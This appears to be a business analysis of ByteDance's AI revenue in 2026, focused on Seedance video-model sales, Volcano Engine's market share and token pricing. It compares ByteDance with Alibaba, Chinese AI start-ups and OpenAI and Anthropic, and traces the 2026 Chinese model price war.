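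Volcano Engine's share of revenue was lower, at a little over 40%, because it charged less per token than the industry average. The market was worth 3.07 billion yuan in 2025, so 40% would be about 1.2 billion yuan, reasonably close to the 1.5 billion that 36Kr reported for Volcano Engine's model sales.

China's model-as-a-service (MaaS) market grew 889.4% year on year to 10.63 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026), an AI-generated article based on IDC's data. 电子产品世界's *中国MaaS市场实现近9倍增长* (2026) gives a matching growth rate. On 29 October, Volcano Engine and Alibaba's cloud unit each announced that it ranked first in IDC's new report, with 45.1% and 46.6% respectively, according to 钛媒体's *火山和阿里MaaS“双第一”的虚与实*.

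Alibaba's figure covers only language models, which produce text and code. In that market, Volcano Engine came third with 10.2%, just behind Zhipu, according to 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一*. Even if language models had made up the entire 10.63 billion yuan, Volcano Engine's share would be less than 1.1 billion over six months, or about 180 million a month. Seedance reportedly earned more than 1 billion in a single month. Volcano Engine's strong revenue position must therefore come mainly from video.

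Programming is the most valuable use of language models, and ByteDance was late to it. Cheng reports that by June it had added little to Volcano Engine's revenue because ByteDance's models were too weak at coding, and that Zhipu had probably gained the most from it. Later that month, ByteDance released Doubao 2.1, which was better at coding and agent tasks. Tan Dai said he hoped language models would eventually become the main source of sales.

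### Why Seedance earns so much

ByteDance released Seedance 2.0 on 10 February 2026. Over the Lunar New Year holiday, it added the model to Doubao, to its video editor CapCut and to Dreamina, its app for making images and videos. So many people tried it that some waited up to ten hours for a clip of 12 to 15 seconds.

In April, Volcano Engine opened the model to business customers through its API. The full version, which could make many videos at once and use licensed likenesses of real people, required an annual contract worth at least 10 million yuan. In *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*, Cheng describes how Zhou Zhipeng, a co-founder of a company that makes AI dramas, took six calls from Volcano Engine's salespeople during one family hike. Zhou worried about being tied to one model for a year but decided to sign the next day, expecting to spend 20 to 30 million yuan a year.

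The official price is about 1 yuan per second of video at 720p, a medium resolution. By early June, Seedance was earning 1 billion yuan a month, enough to buy nearly 280,000 hours of video at that price.

Customers will pay this much because filming costs far more. A distributor quoted by Cheng says a short drama about 100 minutes long costs 500,000 to 1 million yuan to shoot with actors, but only 50,000 to 100,000 yuan to make with AI. If a studio generates five clips for every one it keeps, it has to buy 30,000 seconds of video to get 100 finished minutes, which costs 30,000 yuan at the official price. The studio still saves hundreds of thousands of yuan compared with filming, and a rival model at half the price would save it only another 15,000. If the cheaper clips look worse, the studio may not want them at all.

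Text models seldom save a customer so much on a single job, and many companies sell similar ones. Sellers have therefore cut the price of ordinary text chat close to the minimum. Seedance had much weaker competition in the spring of 2026. It cost almost twice as much as other Chinese video models of the same generation, and ByteDance gave no discounts, even to its own apps. By one estimate, 95% of companies in the short-drama industry used it.

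Video may also be cheaper to produce than its price suggests. Generating it takes a lot of computation, but an entrepreneur told 36Kr that it depends less than generating text does on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. A seller can therefore use cheaper Chinese chips instead of scarce Nvidia ones.

LatePost reported that Seedance's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of running the model, was 70%. Several people in the industry told 36Kr they thought it was 90%. Tan said the real figure was not that high, but gave no number. He had a reason to play it down, since customers who hear of a 90% margin are likely to ask for a discount. Neither estimate includes the cost of training the next version.

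A high margin also depends on staying ahead of rival models. Kuaishou's Kling once held nearly 80% of the video-generation market, according to a marketing manager at a video company. After Seedance 2.0 came out, it took almost 70% of calls on one platform that offers several models. A better model from Kling or Google could take customers from ByteDance just as quickly, although annual contracts would slow the loss.

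Sales abroad have since become more important. In November, a person close to Volcano Engine said that overseas customers supplied half of Seedance's revenue and that overseas revenue had grown nearly fivefold in six months, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026). 李's *Seedance海外收入占比已达50% 腾讯位列Seedance中国区客户前三* (2026) attributes the same numbers to a similarly described source, so the two reports may not be independent.

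Neither report gives the amount in yuan. If overseas customers supplied 20% of May's 1 billion yuan in revenue, fivefold growth would raise overseas revenue from 200 million to 1 billion, and the total to 2 billion. If they already supplied 40%, the total would be 4 billion. The starting share is unclear. In early June, 王 wrote in *单月营收超10亿元，Seedance 2.0撑起火山引擎MaaS狂奔* that the overseas API was not yet fully open and that most revenue came from China and parts of Asia, but gave no percentages.

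凤凰网科技's *Seedance海外收入占比达50%，过去半年增长近5倍* (2026) attributes much of the overseas growth to copyright agreements. The Motion Picture Association, which represents Hollywood studios, demanded in February that ByteDance stop infringing its members' copyrights, and they signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August. But the six months of growth began around May, so the memorandum can explain only part of it. Wider access to the API probably also helped.

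In China, Tencent was among Seedance's three largest customers and the video site Bilibili among its ten largest. More than a quarter of customers were outside the internet industry, including manufacturers, retailers and schools, though their share of spending may be much smaller.

### What is a token worth?

ByteDance's Doubao models handled 180 trillion tokens a day in June, or 65,700 trillion a year at that rate. Annualised revenue of 27.2 billion yuan therefore works out to about 0.41 yuan per million tokens.

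This figure averages very different uses, so it isn't a price anyone pays. The 180 trillion tokens include free and internal use, and they cover both text and video, which can cost dozens of times as much per token as text. The invented figures below produce the same average.

| Invented use | Tokens | Price per million tokens | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chats and ByteDance's own apps | 94 million | 0 | 0 |
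| Text for paying customers | 5.5 million | 2 yuan | 11 yuan |
| Video for paying customers | 0.5 million | 60 yuan | 30 yuan |
| Total | 100 million | 0.41 yuan on average | 41 yuan |

In this example, video uses 0.5% of the tokens but brings in almost three-quarters of the revenue. If ByteDance doubled the number of free chats, average revenue per token would fall by almost half, even if every customer paid the same as before.

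IDC's figures better reflect what companies pay, because they leave out free and internal use. Companies in China spent 10.63 billion yuan on 2,858 trillion tokens in the first half of 2026, or about 3.7 yuan per million tokens. That is nine times ByteDance's average and more than double the 1.6 yuan that IDC's figures imply for 2025. The increase since 2025 is probably because customers bought more video and used more expensive models.

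The same data suggest that paying companies account for only a small part of ByteDance's tokens. The Chinese market averaged about 16 trillion tokens a day in the first half of the year. Even if Volcano Engine had handled all of them, they would have been less than a sixth of the 100 trillion a day that ByteDance reported in March. If it had handled half, they would have been about 8%. IDC may count tokens differently from ByteDance, and its figures leave out customers abroad, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

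Token use can also grow without more users or more revenue. Li Boxun, chief technology officer of the computing company Infinigence AI, said that a typical exchange with an early chatbot ran to a few hundred Chinese characters. By 2026 the average was more than 50,000 tokens, according to The Business Times' *The AI token takeover in China* (2026).

### Doubao, Dreamina and consumers who pay

LatePost reported that before June 2026, the Doubao app earned less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from shopping commissions. When someone asked Doubao to recommend a rice cooker and bought one through the Douyin shop inside the app, ByteDance took a cut of the sale. At 1 million yuan a day, commissions would bring in 365 million yuan a year, little more than 1% of the $4 billion. The total may not include them, since TMTPost's definition covers only model-as-a-service and AI subscriptions.

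On 24 June, ByteDance introduced subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month. Ordinary chat stayed free, but a writer for 虎嗅网 found the free allowance for office tasks too small for regular use. One outside estimate, which 虎嗅网 calls unverified, is that Doubao lost about 6.1 million users after the change, or 1.8% of its audience. They seem to have been mostly occasional users. ByteDance has not said how many people subscribed, and the estimate doesn't show how many of the remaining users began to pay.

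One million subscribers on the cheapest tier would bring in 68 million yuan a month, or 3% of ByteDance's AI revenue for July. If 1% of Doubao's 382 million monthly users had subscribed, they would have brought in at least 260 million yuan, or more than 11%. Tencent's research institute estimates that 9.8% of Chinese consumers pay for some form of AI. Doubao can't have reached that rate in July, because 9.8% of its users would have paid more than ByteDance's entire AI revenue for the month, even on the cheapest tier.

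Dreamina earned more than Doubao in the spring. After long queues at New Year, it let subscribers buy credits and move ahead in the queue. According to Cheng, a strategy employee at a large technology company estimated Dreamina's revenue at about 140 million yuan in March and 210 to 220 million in April, almost all from Seedance 2.0. This is an outsider's estimate, and revenue may not have stayed at April's level. If it did, Dreamina brought in more than 9% of July's total.

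### Cars and other devices

Carmakers pay ByteDance to put its models into dashboards, so drivers can ask for directions, change the temperature or choose music by voice. They generally pay according to how much drivers use the service. IDC valued China's market for in-car AI software and services at 710 million yuan in the first half of 2026 and gave Volcano Engine a 45% share, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). That share is about 320 million yuan, or 53 million a month. Volcano Engine's MaaS revenue already includes the part that comes from model access.

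By October, Doubao models were in more than 7 million cars from 50 brands. Dividing 320 million yuan by 7 million cars gives about 46 yuan per car for six months. The actual figure was probably somewhat higher, because fewer cars had the models in the first half of the year.

IDC expects the market to reach 1.66 billion yuan for all of 2026 and 4.71 billion by 2030. If Volcano Engine kept its 45% share, its sales in this market would be about 2.1 billion yuan in 2030, less than ByteDance earned from all its AI products in July 2026. Alibaba holds a similar share of a much larger market, renting general computing power to the car industry, which was worth 8.34 billion yuan in the same half-year, according to 钛媒体. Phone makers and banks also buy ByteDance's models, but 虎嗅网 doesn't report how much revenue they bring in.

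### Do the parts add up to $4 billion?

At 2.3 billion yuan a month, the July rate leaves room for all of these products, provided that Seedance is counted only once.

| Source of revenue | Yuan a month | Basis | Part of the $4 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance on Volcano Engine | Over 1 billion by early June | Unnamed sources, in Cheng | Yes |
| Other models on Volcano Engine | Less than Seedance | Tan, in Cheng | Yes |
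| Dreamina | 210–220 million in April | Outsider's estimate, in Cheng | Probably |
| Doubao subscriptions | Not disclosed | None | Probably |
| Doubao shopping commissions | Under about 30 million | LatePost, in 虎嗅网 | Probably not |
| AI in cars | About 53 million | IDC, in Gasgoo | Partly, within model sales |

Volcano Engine's MaaS target of 15 billion yuan includes Seedance's revenue. Tan described Seedance as supplying more than half of MaaS revenue, and its success was the reason for raising the target. Adding Seedance's 12 billion yuan a year (1 billion a month) to the target would therefore count it twice. The resulting 27 billion is almost exactly the 27.2 billion that ByteDance announced, but the match is a coincidence.

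Without the double counting, these products would bring in about 2.2 billion yuan a month, with just over 1 billion from Seedance, just under 1 billion from other models and 0.2 billion from Dreamina. Doubao's new subscriptions could account for the rest of ByteDance's AI revenue. But nearly 1 billion for the other models looks too high, since IDC's data imply that Volcano Engine's language models averaged at most 180 million yuan a month in China. Image and speech models and foreign customers would have to make up the difference. More likely, Seedance's monthly revenue had grown well past 1 billion yuan by July.

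Some of these amounts may also overlap, because ByteDance's own apps pay full price for Seedance and the $4 billion may include these payments. Bundling also makes it less clear how much each model earns. A Volcano Engine employee joked to 张 and 邓 (2026), in *毛利率或达90%，中国第一台大模型印钞机启动了*, that the company sold Seedance like a luxury brand, asking buyers to also take some of Seedream, its image model. A studio that wanted only video would then add to the revenue of both models.

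### How much comes from businesses?

Huxiu (虎嗅网) estimates that about nine-tenths of ByteDance's AI revenue comes from businesses. It reasons that Volcano Engine's model sales are in the billions of yuan, while the Doubao app was earning less than 1 million a day. The general conclusion is sound, because no plausible number of Doubao subscribers in July would have made consumers the main source of revenue.

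Businesses' exact share is less certain because the Doubao figure comes from before the paid tiers and the estimate leaves out Dreamina. If Dreamina still earned 215 million yuan in July and Doubao had 1 million subscribers on the cheapest tier, the two apps would have brought in about 12% of the total. With 3 million subscribers, that would rise to 18%. Businesses' share would then be between 80% and 90%.

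The answer also depends on who counts as a business. A freelancer who makes ads with a Dreamina subscription uses a consumer app for paid work, while a large studio buys the same model through Volcano Engine. Many people who pay 200 or 500 yuan a month for Doubao probably use it for their jobs too. If they count as businesses, the nine-tenths figure may be right after all.

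## How does ByteDance compare with Alibaba, Tencent, the start-ups and the American laboratories?

ByteDance probably earned more from AI models and subscriptions in July 2026 than any other Chinese company. It also said it earned more than all of them combined, but whether that is true depends on which companies count as rivals and on how Alibaba, which trains the Qwen models and runs a large cloud business, measures its AI sales. By September, the two leading American laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had annualised revenue of about ten times and sixteen times ByteDance's July rate, respectively.

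### The published figures

Most of the figures below are annualised rates from research firms, journalists or people close to the companies, and they cover different months. The largest Chinese figure comes from Alibaba's results for July to September, which *连续13个季度三位数增长，阿里AI商业化进入收获期* (程, 2026) reported on 20 November. Rhodium Group's estimates for Chinese companies use data from March to August.

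| Company | Annualised revenue | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Who said it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | $4 billion | July | Model sales and AI subscriptions | ByteDance |
| Alibaba | 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) | May | AI models and applications | Alibaba, in 虎嗅网 |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion | August | Mainly model sales, according to 张 | Rhodium Group, in 凤凰网 |
| Alibaba | 71.7 billion yuan ($10.5 billion) | July–September, times four | All AI-related products, including computing power | Alibaba, in 程 |
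| Zhipu | $1 billion | July | Model access and coding subscriptions | Unnamed sources, in 虎嗅网 |
| Zhipu | $1.8 billion | By September | Not stated | Zhipu, in China Money Network |
| DeepSeek | $400–500 million | July | About 90% model access | Unnamed sources, in 虎嗅网 |
| DeepSeek | About $1 billion | September | Not stated | Epoch AI, in 张 |
| Moonshot AI | $300 million | June | Over 70% model access | Unnamed sources, in 虎嗅网 |
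| Moonshot AI | $1 billion | By September | Not stated | Rhodium Group, in China Money Network |
| MiniMax | $800 million | By September | Not stated | Rhodium Group, in China Money Network |
| Kuaishou | About $400 million | March–August | Not stated | Remainder of Rhodium Group's total |
| Tencent | No comparable figure | | | |
| Baidu | No comparable figure | | | |
| OpenAI | $40 billion | September | Whole company | Epoch AI, in 张 |
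| Anthropic | $65 billion | September | Whole company | Epoch AI, in 张 |

Kuaishou, the short-video company behind the Kling video model, is one of the seven companies in Rhodium Group's total of $10.7 billion. Subtracting the other six companies' figures leaves about $400 million for Kuaishou, although rounding could easily move that by $100 million.

The start-ups grew fastest. Zhipu's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January to $1.6 billion by August, according to 凤凰网. Installing models on customers' own computers brought in 73.7% of its revenue in 2025 but only 13.5% in the first half of 2026, as Zhipu moved towards selling access online, 张 reports. MiniMax, which makes companion and video apps as well as models, had audited revenue of $79 million in 2025, according to 虎嗅's *DeepSeek涨价背后* (2026). Nearly three-quarters of that came from outside mainland China.

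Tencent and Baidu are harder to compare because they mostly put their models into their existing products. When a better model improves an advertisement in WeChat or a Baidu search result, the company counts any extra money as advertising revenue. Rhodium Group's list of AI revenues includes neither company.

Tencent's figure is missing, but one of its models was among the five most used in mid-July on OpenRouter, the marketplace for access to models, according to Fortune (2026). Still, Tencent may have had less computing power to sell than its rivals. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capital expenditure fell in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba could make its own.

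### Did ByteDance earn more than all the others combined?

The four rival figures available when ByteDance made its announcement support the claim. Alibaba's 8 billion yuan, Zhipu's 6.8 billion, Moonshot's 2 billion and DeepSeek's 3.4 billion, the top of its range, add up to 20.2 billion yuan, compared with ByteDance's 27.2 billion.

That leaves a margin of 7 billion yuan, but the list is incomplete and partly out of date. It omits MiniMax and Kuaishou, which together total about 8 billion yuan in Rhodium Group's later figures. Alibaba's figure is from May, when the company expected to pass 10 billion yuan by the end of June. Adding the two missing companies and using Alibaba's forecast for the end of June changes the result.

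| Rivals included | Combined annualised revenue | More than ByteDance's 27.2 billion yuan? |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba in May, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot | 20.2 billion yuan | No |
| The four start-ups: Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | 17.6 billion yuan | No |
| Those four, Kuaishou and Alibaba's June forecast | About 30 billion yuan | Yes |
| Alibaba's AI-related products alone, April–June | About 50 billion yuan | Yes |

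The third total is probably a little too high for July, because MiniMax was growing quickly and its figure may come from August. On this definition, ByteDance and its rivals were too close to tell whether the claim was true. Including Tencent and Baidu would raise the rivals' total by an unknown amount.

ByteDance's lead over the start-ups alone is much clearer. But any reasonable list of Chinese model developers should include Alibaba, which trains one of China's best-known families of models and sells access to it. ByteDance could argue for counting only companies whose main business is models, though that rule would exclude ByteDance as well as Alibaba, because ByteDance earns most of its money from advertising and shopping.

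Alibaba's 8 billion yuan is almost certainly only part of Alibaba Cloud's AI revenue, a category the company calls AI models and application services. 虎嗅网 describes it as all of the unit's AI revenue, including rented computing power and projects for government customers, but Alibaba's AI-related products had already reached an annualised 35.8 billion yuan in the quarter to March, according to 虎嗅.

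If TMTPost's definition of ByteDance's $4 billion is right, the fairer comparison is with Alibaba's revenue from models and applications, not its larger figure for AI-related products. For example, a carmaker might pay Alibaba 90 yuan for computers on which to train its own driving software, and 10 yuan to use Qwen in its help centre. Alibaba would count all 100 yuan under AI-related products, but only 10 yuan under models and applications. If the carmaker bought the same two services from Volcano Engine, only the 10 yuan would count towards ByteDance's $4 billion.

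Adding Alibaba's larger figure to the start-ups' revenue would also double-count whatever the start-ups spend on Alibaba's cloud services. Rhodium Group notes that AI laboratories are major buyers of computing power from the big cloud companies.

Alibaba's larger figure, 35.8 billion yuan (about $5.3 billion), exceeds ByteDance's $4 billion, which the South China Morning Post described as the largest AI revenue any Chinese company had publicly claimed. The newspaper's description is right only for revenue from models and AI subscriptions, excluding the computing power that cloud companies rent out.

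The start-ups have also caught up with ByteDance's July rate. In Rhodium Group's figures, ByteDance's six rivals had $6.7 billion combined, or $4.3 billion without Alibaba. ByteDance has probably grown since July too, but it would need a newer and much larger figure to repeat the claim.

### Has Alibaba overtaken ByteDance?

Alibaba was already ahead by its broad measure before ByteDance's announcement, and it has since grown quickly. Its AI-related products brought in $1.82 billion from April to June, according to 张, and $2.67 billion from July to September, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that these products made up 49% of the cloud unit's recurring revenue from outside customers. In a transcript of the call, Wu lists AI laboratories, state-owned companies, carmakers and biotechnology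 firms among the customers. Many of them rent computers to train or run their own models.

On the narrower measure, ByteDance was probably still ahead in early December. Alibaba's rate of $2.4 billion in August was three-fifths of ByteDance's in July. In May, Alibaba had set a year-end target of 30 billion yuan, about $4.4 billion, and on 19 November ITBear's *阿里吴泳铭谈MaaS与新模型节奏 全年ARR目标不变* (2026) reported that Wu had left it unchanged. To reach it, Alibaba would have to grow by more than 80% in the last four months of the year, which is plausible because its rate roughly doubled between May and August.

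Meeting the target would take Alibaba past ByteDance's July figure, but ByteDance was growing too. It had raised its 2026 target for model sales to $4 billion, according to 张's summary of the Epoch AI report. If that target covers the full year, ByteDance expects an average month in 2026 to be about as good as July, so later months would have to be stronger to make up for the weaker earlier ones. The $4 billion may instead be the July rate, mistaken for a target, because it is nearly double the 15 billion yuan target reported in June.

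Alibaba also reports revenue from "AI labs and applications", which could be mistaken for its model revenue because the amounts are similar. This revenue was 4.44 billion yuan in July to September, an annual rate of 17.8 billion yuan, which is close to Rhodium Group's figure of $2.4 billion (16.3 billion yuan). But it had grown by only 51% in a year, far too slowly for a business whose revenue rate had doubled in three months. Wu also described model-as-a-service as part of the cloud business, which Alibaba reports separately.

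### How far behind the American laboratories is it?

In September 2026, six Chinese companies were together earning $11 billion a year from AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic were earning $105 billion, according to *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, a report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* dates the report to 6 October. Several news sites repeated the comparison, including EconoTimes on 10 November and Yeni Akit, in *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketlerinin geliri ABD’li iki rakibinin onda biri düzeyinde* (2026), on 13 November. The figures were two months old by then.

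The total for the six companies combines $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Zhipu, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. Rhodium Group had published almost the same numbers in September, including $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI. The two reports probably share many of their sources, so their agreement adds little confidence.

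Rhodium Group puts DeepSeek's revenue at $500 million, while Epoch AI puts it at about $1 billion. China Money Network gives the company's valuation as $74 billion, or 163 times its revenue. On Epoch AI's figure, the multiple would be 74. OpenAI's was 34 and Anthropic's 21, so at either multiple investors were paying much more for each dollar of DeepSeek's revenue.

Other comparisons with OpenAI vary widely. On 1 August, 虎嗅网 put OpenAI's mid-year rate at $25 billion, about six times ByteDance's, while TMTPost put it at $60 billion, or fifteen times.

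The lower figure was probably out of date. Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, cites Epoch AI data that put OpenAI at about $24 billion in early 2026. Anthropic was at about $19 billion then and had more than tripled that by September. Comparing ByteDance's July rate with an American figure from the winter therefore makes the gap look much smaller than it was.

TMTPost's figure of $60 billion for OpenAI in July is probably too high, since two research groups put the company at $40 billion in September. TMTPost derived its figure from a CNBC report that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue in July had exceeded that of the whole second quarter, but the article doesn't give the further information needed to turn that comparison into a dollar amount. Citing Axios, TMTPost also puts Anthropic at about $71 billion, somewhat more than the September estimates.

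Part of Anthropic's revenue lead over OpenAI comes from a difference in accounting. When customers buy model use through another company's cloud, Anthropic records the full payment as revenue, while OpenAI records only its own share, according to Epoch AI. This matters less for ByteDance's own models, which it sells mainly through its own cloud.

Epoch AI also cites an estimate by the research firm Exponential View that the generative AI industry was earning $175 billion a year in June 2026, excluding double-counted revenue. ByteDance's $4 billion would be a little over 2% of that.

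### Why does wide use bring in so little money?

Chinese models had overtaken American models in token use on OpenRouter by early June 2026, according to an analysis of more than 450 trillion tokens that 虎嗅 cites. By mid-July, Chinese companies had made six of the ten most used models there, including the top five.

This use can bring in little money, according to data from Vercel, an American cloud company for software developers. Its gateway passes requests from customers' programs to different models. In June 2026, open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, handled 29% of the tokens but accounted for less than 4% of spending. Anthropic's models handled 32% of the tokens and accounted for 61% of spending. Customers spent more than 13 times as much per token on Anthropic's models as on open-weight ones. Vercel estimated spending from list prices, so discounts could change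 the ratio, though probably not enough to close the gap.

These platforms cover only part of the market. Their customers are largely developers who can switch models easily, and many other companies buy directly from a laboratory. Fortune (2026) cites data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, showing that only 6.1% of its customers that spent money on AI in July paid for platforms that serve open models, up from 4.5% in January. Not all open-weight models are Chinese, although DeepSeek alone accounted for 22.6% of Vercel's tokens in June.

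Low prices explain much of the gap. DeepSeek's V4 Flash costs $0.28 per million output tokens and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 costs $25, according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*. This is an extreme comparison between a small, fast model and an expensive one. OpenRouter's staff said that Chinese open-weight models are typically 60% to 90% cheaper than the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

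Many customers use both Chinese and American models. Ruben Garcia Jr., a developer in Dallas, spends about $700 a month on models, according to a Rest of World report cited by 虎嗅. He spends $200 of that on Chinese models, which do about 90% of his tasks, including most of the coding, and $500 on Claude and ChatGPT for difficult planning and checking. A Chinese AI company could take over more of his routine work without earning much more, because most of his budget goes to the few tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

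Chinese developers also lose revenue when other companies run their models. If Alibaba releases the files for a Qwen model, an American cloud company can run it and charge customers for it, often without paying Alibaba. Airbnb uses Qwen, but its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company isn't an Alibaba customer. Airbnb told CNBC that it uses Chinese open-weight models only to a limited extent and only through American providers. This use may add to Chinese models' share of tokens without bringing Alibaba any direct revenue.

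On OpenRouter, outside companies handled about 75% of the tokens for Zhipu's GLM-5 and about 70% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro over one day in mid-September, according to EconoTimes. A developer's share of the money can be even smaller than its share of the tokens. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek received only about 8% of customers' spending on its models, 张 reports. That figure probably comes from a limited sample, because if it applied everywhere and DeepSeek earned $1 billion a year, customers would be spending over $12 billion on its models, more than the six Chinese companies' combined AI revenue.

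Some developers are trying to recover part of this money. In July, Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model under a licence that requires anyone selling access to it to sign a separate agreement if their annualised revenue is above $20 million. Moonshot was reportedly seeking up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. Zhipu agreed to share revenue with Amazon, which added GLM-5.3 to its cloud service in October. Moonshot's licence may be hard to enforce, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights and because Moonshot can't easily see who is using them.

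Alibaba can afford to give models away more easily than a start-up can, because a customer that builds its software around Qwen may later rent Alibaba's computers to run it. Wu has argued that open models increase demand for the company's cloud. DeepSeek has no large cloud business that could benefit.

Only a small share of consumer app users pay, in any country. About 5% of ChatGPT's users paid in 2025, and about 6% of MiniMax's app users paid in the first nine months of that year, according to 张. Chinese apps often charge less, however. A standard plan for MiniMax's video app Hailuo cost as little as 55 yuan (about $8), while ChatGPT Plus started at $20. Doubao's cheapest plan costs about half as much as ChatGPT Plus.

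ByteDance avoids some of these difficulties in its sales to businesses because its models are closed and Seedance sells at a high price. Its main weakness relative to the American laboratories is probably programming, which had brought it little revenue by June. On Vercel, Anthropic received at least 72% of spending on coding agents, background agents and app-building programs.

The comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic also leaves out money that ByteDance's models help it earn elsewhere. Producers released about 128,000 short dramas in China in the first quarter of 2026, more than 95% of them AI-generated, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. Producers buy advertisements on Douyin to find viewers. An industry insider cited by 张 said that advertisers of AI dramas spent 120 million yuan a day on ByteDance's platforms at the peak. ByteDance's entire AI business was earning about 75 million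 yuan a day in July. Some of that advertising would have existed without AI, and average spending may have been much lower than the peak, but Seedance may bring ByteDance substantial advertising revenue that the $4 billion doesn't include.

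## What did the price war of 2026 do to prices and margins?

In May and June 2026, Chinese AI companies cut the prices of many existing models by half or more. DeepSeek, which had started the cuts, raised its prices steeply in August and lowered them again in September. ByteDance's margins probably suffered little, because most of its model revenue came from Seedance and it responded to the cuts mainly with a second, cheaper video model. Text models are a bigger problem for ByteDance because DeepSeek charges far less for its own.

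### A year of rises and cuts

The year began with price rises. Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) mentions increases before the summer but doesn't name the companies that raised prices. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, monitored Chinese model services from January to August. It converted different billing methods to a common scale and put the average price at 13.46 yuan, up from 6.8 yuan in the second half of 2025, according to 科学网's *信通院报告：大模型价格回升明显，词元价格翻倍* (2026).

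In late May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4-Pro model permanent. A million output tokens now cost 6 yuan, which implies an earlier price of about 24 yuan. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, then cut the prices of its MiMo-V2.5 models by up to 99%.

More companies cut prices in June. Tencent cut the price of one of its own models by nearly 70%, MiniMax halved the price of its new M3 series, and Alibaba took 50% off Qwen3.7-Max for a shopping festival, according to *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026). *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhou, 2026), an English adaptation of a LatePost article, reports that Tencent also cut its cloud prices for DeepSeek's V4 models by up to 97.5%.

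ByteDance joined the price war on 15 June with Seedance 2.0 Mini, a video model that costs 23 yuan per million tokens, half the price of the standard version. Customers who start from an existing video pay 14 yuan. ByteDance also offered rebates on Coze, its platform for building agents.

Two weeks later, on 29 June, DeepSeek told customers that it would double its prices from 9 a.m. to noon and from 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. Beijing time, according to Jiang's *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (2026). iXBT's *Зафиксирован слом модели ценообразования на рынке КНР* (2026) says the surcharge began in July. But 智东西's *10倍级增速！曝DeepSeek前七个月收入4.75亿* (2026) says DeepSeek first charged different prices by the hour in August, so the June plan probably never took effect in its original form.

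The August increase was much larger. TechNode's *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases* (2026) reported on 6 August that DeepSeek had notified customers of a substantial rise, and the new prices began on 17 August. V4-Pro's output price rose from 6 yuan to 27 at peak times and 13.5 at other times (张, *DeepSeek宣布API涨价，8月17日起峰值价格最高涨至27元，新版V4 Pro正式上线*), so the peak price was higher than before the May cut. *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (Rai, 2026) reports that the peak output price for the smaller V4-Flash rose from $0.28 to $1.32.

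On 10 September, DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash and lowered its prices. The cut reversed only part of the August rise, though 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续*, treats it as a continuation of the price war. Output now cost 4 yuan off-peak and 8 yuan at peak, up from 2 yuan for V4-Flash before August. V4-Pro users benefited more, because from 14 September DeepSeek sent their requests to V4.1-Flash and charged them its lower price.

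Some prices rose in October and others fell. Calloway (2026) found in *Alibaba quietly tripled DeepSeek prices* that Alibaba had raised the output price of a version of V4-Flash on its cloud from $0.40 to $1.32, while Zhipu had cut the price of one model by 85%. These figures come from a newsletter's own price tracker, but DeepSeek had also charged $1.32 at peak times in August, so Alibaba may have copied that price.

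Later that month, several developers sold tokens during China's biggest online shopping festival, Double 11, for the first time. They offered almost no discounts. Zhipu's cheapest monthly coding plan fell from 118 to 115 yuan on one site, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLM Firms Launch Double 11 Campaigns to Boost Token Awareness*. There seems to have been no further round of cuts like June's by early December.

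### Did AI become cheaper or more expensive?

The research institute found that average prices had doubled. According to iXBT, however, an index by the data company Silicon Data shows the average price of running models falling from $2.04 per million tokens in late May to about $1.17 in August, its lowest level of the year.

Both measures can be right. Suppose a company sells one model for 8 yuan per million tokens, then cuts its price to 4 yuan and introduces a more capable model at 24. Its average list price rises from 8 to 14 yuan, although customers who keep using the old model pay half as much as before. The two measures also cover different periods. The institute compares most of 2026 with late 2025, so it includes the price rises early in the year, while the index figures start just as the cuts began.

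Customers' spending also depends on which models they choose. On the American platform Vercel, token use rose 29% in June and spending rose 27%, so the average price per token hardly changed in the busiest month of the price war, according to 虎嗅. Price cuts on individual models may have had little effect on that average because customers were switching to more expensive models. However, Vercel's customers are mostly developers outside China, and Chinese companies may have behaved differently.

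### Why cut prices when computing power is scarce?

Computing power was scarce throughout this period. The Business Times reports that by July, prices for some memory chips had more than doubled and manufacturers had sold most of their capacity for the coming year. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough machines. The average wait for Chinese models to start answering rose from 0.78 seconds in 2025 to 1.26 seconds in August 2026, though the institute attributes this partly to larger models and longer requests.

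Although a shortage of machines would normally lead sellers to raise prices, Chinese developers were also learning to get more out of each machine, chiefly by avoiding repeated work. When a model reads a request, it computes intermediate results for every token, and the seller can keep these in a store called the KV cache. If the next request begins with the same text, the model can load the stored results and process only the new text.

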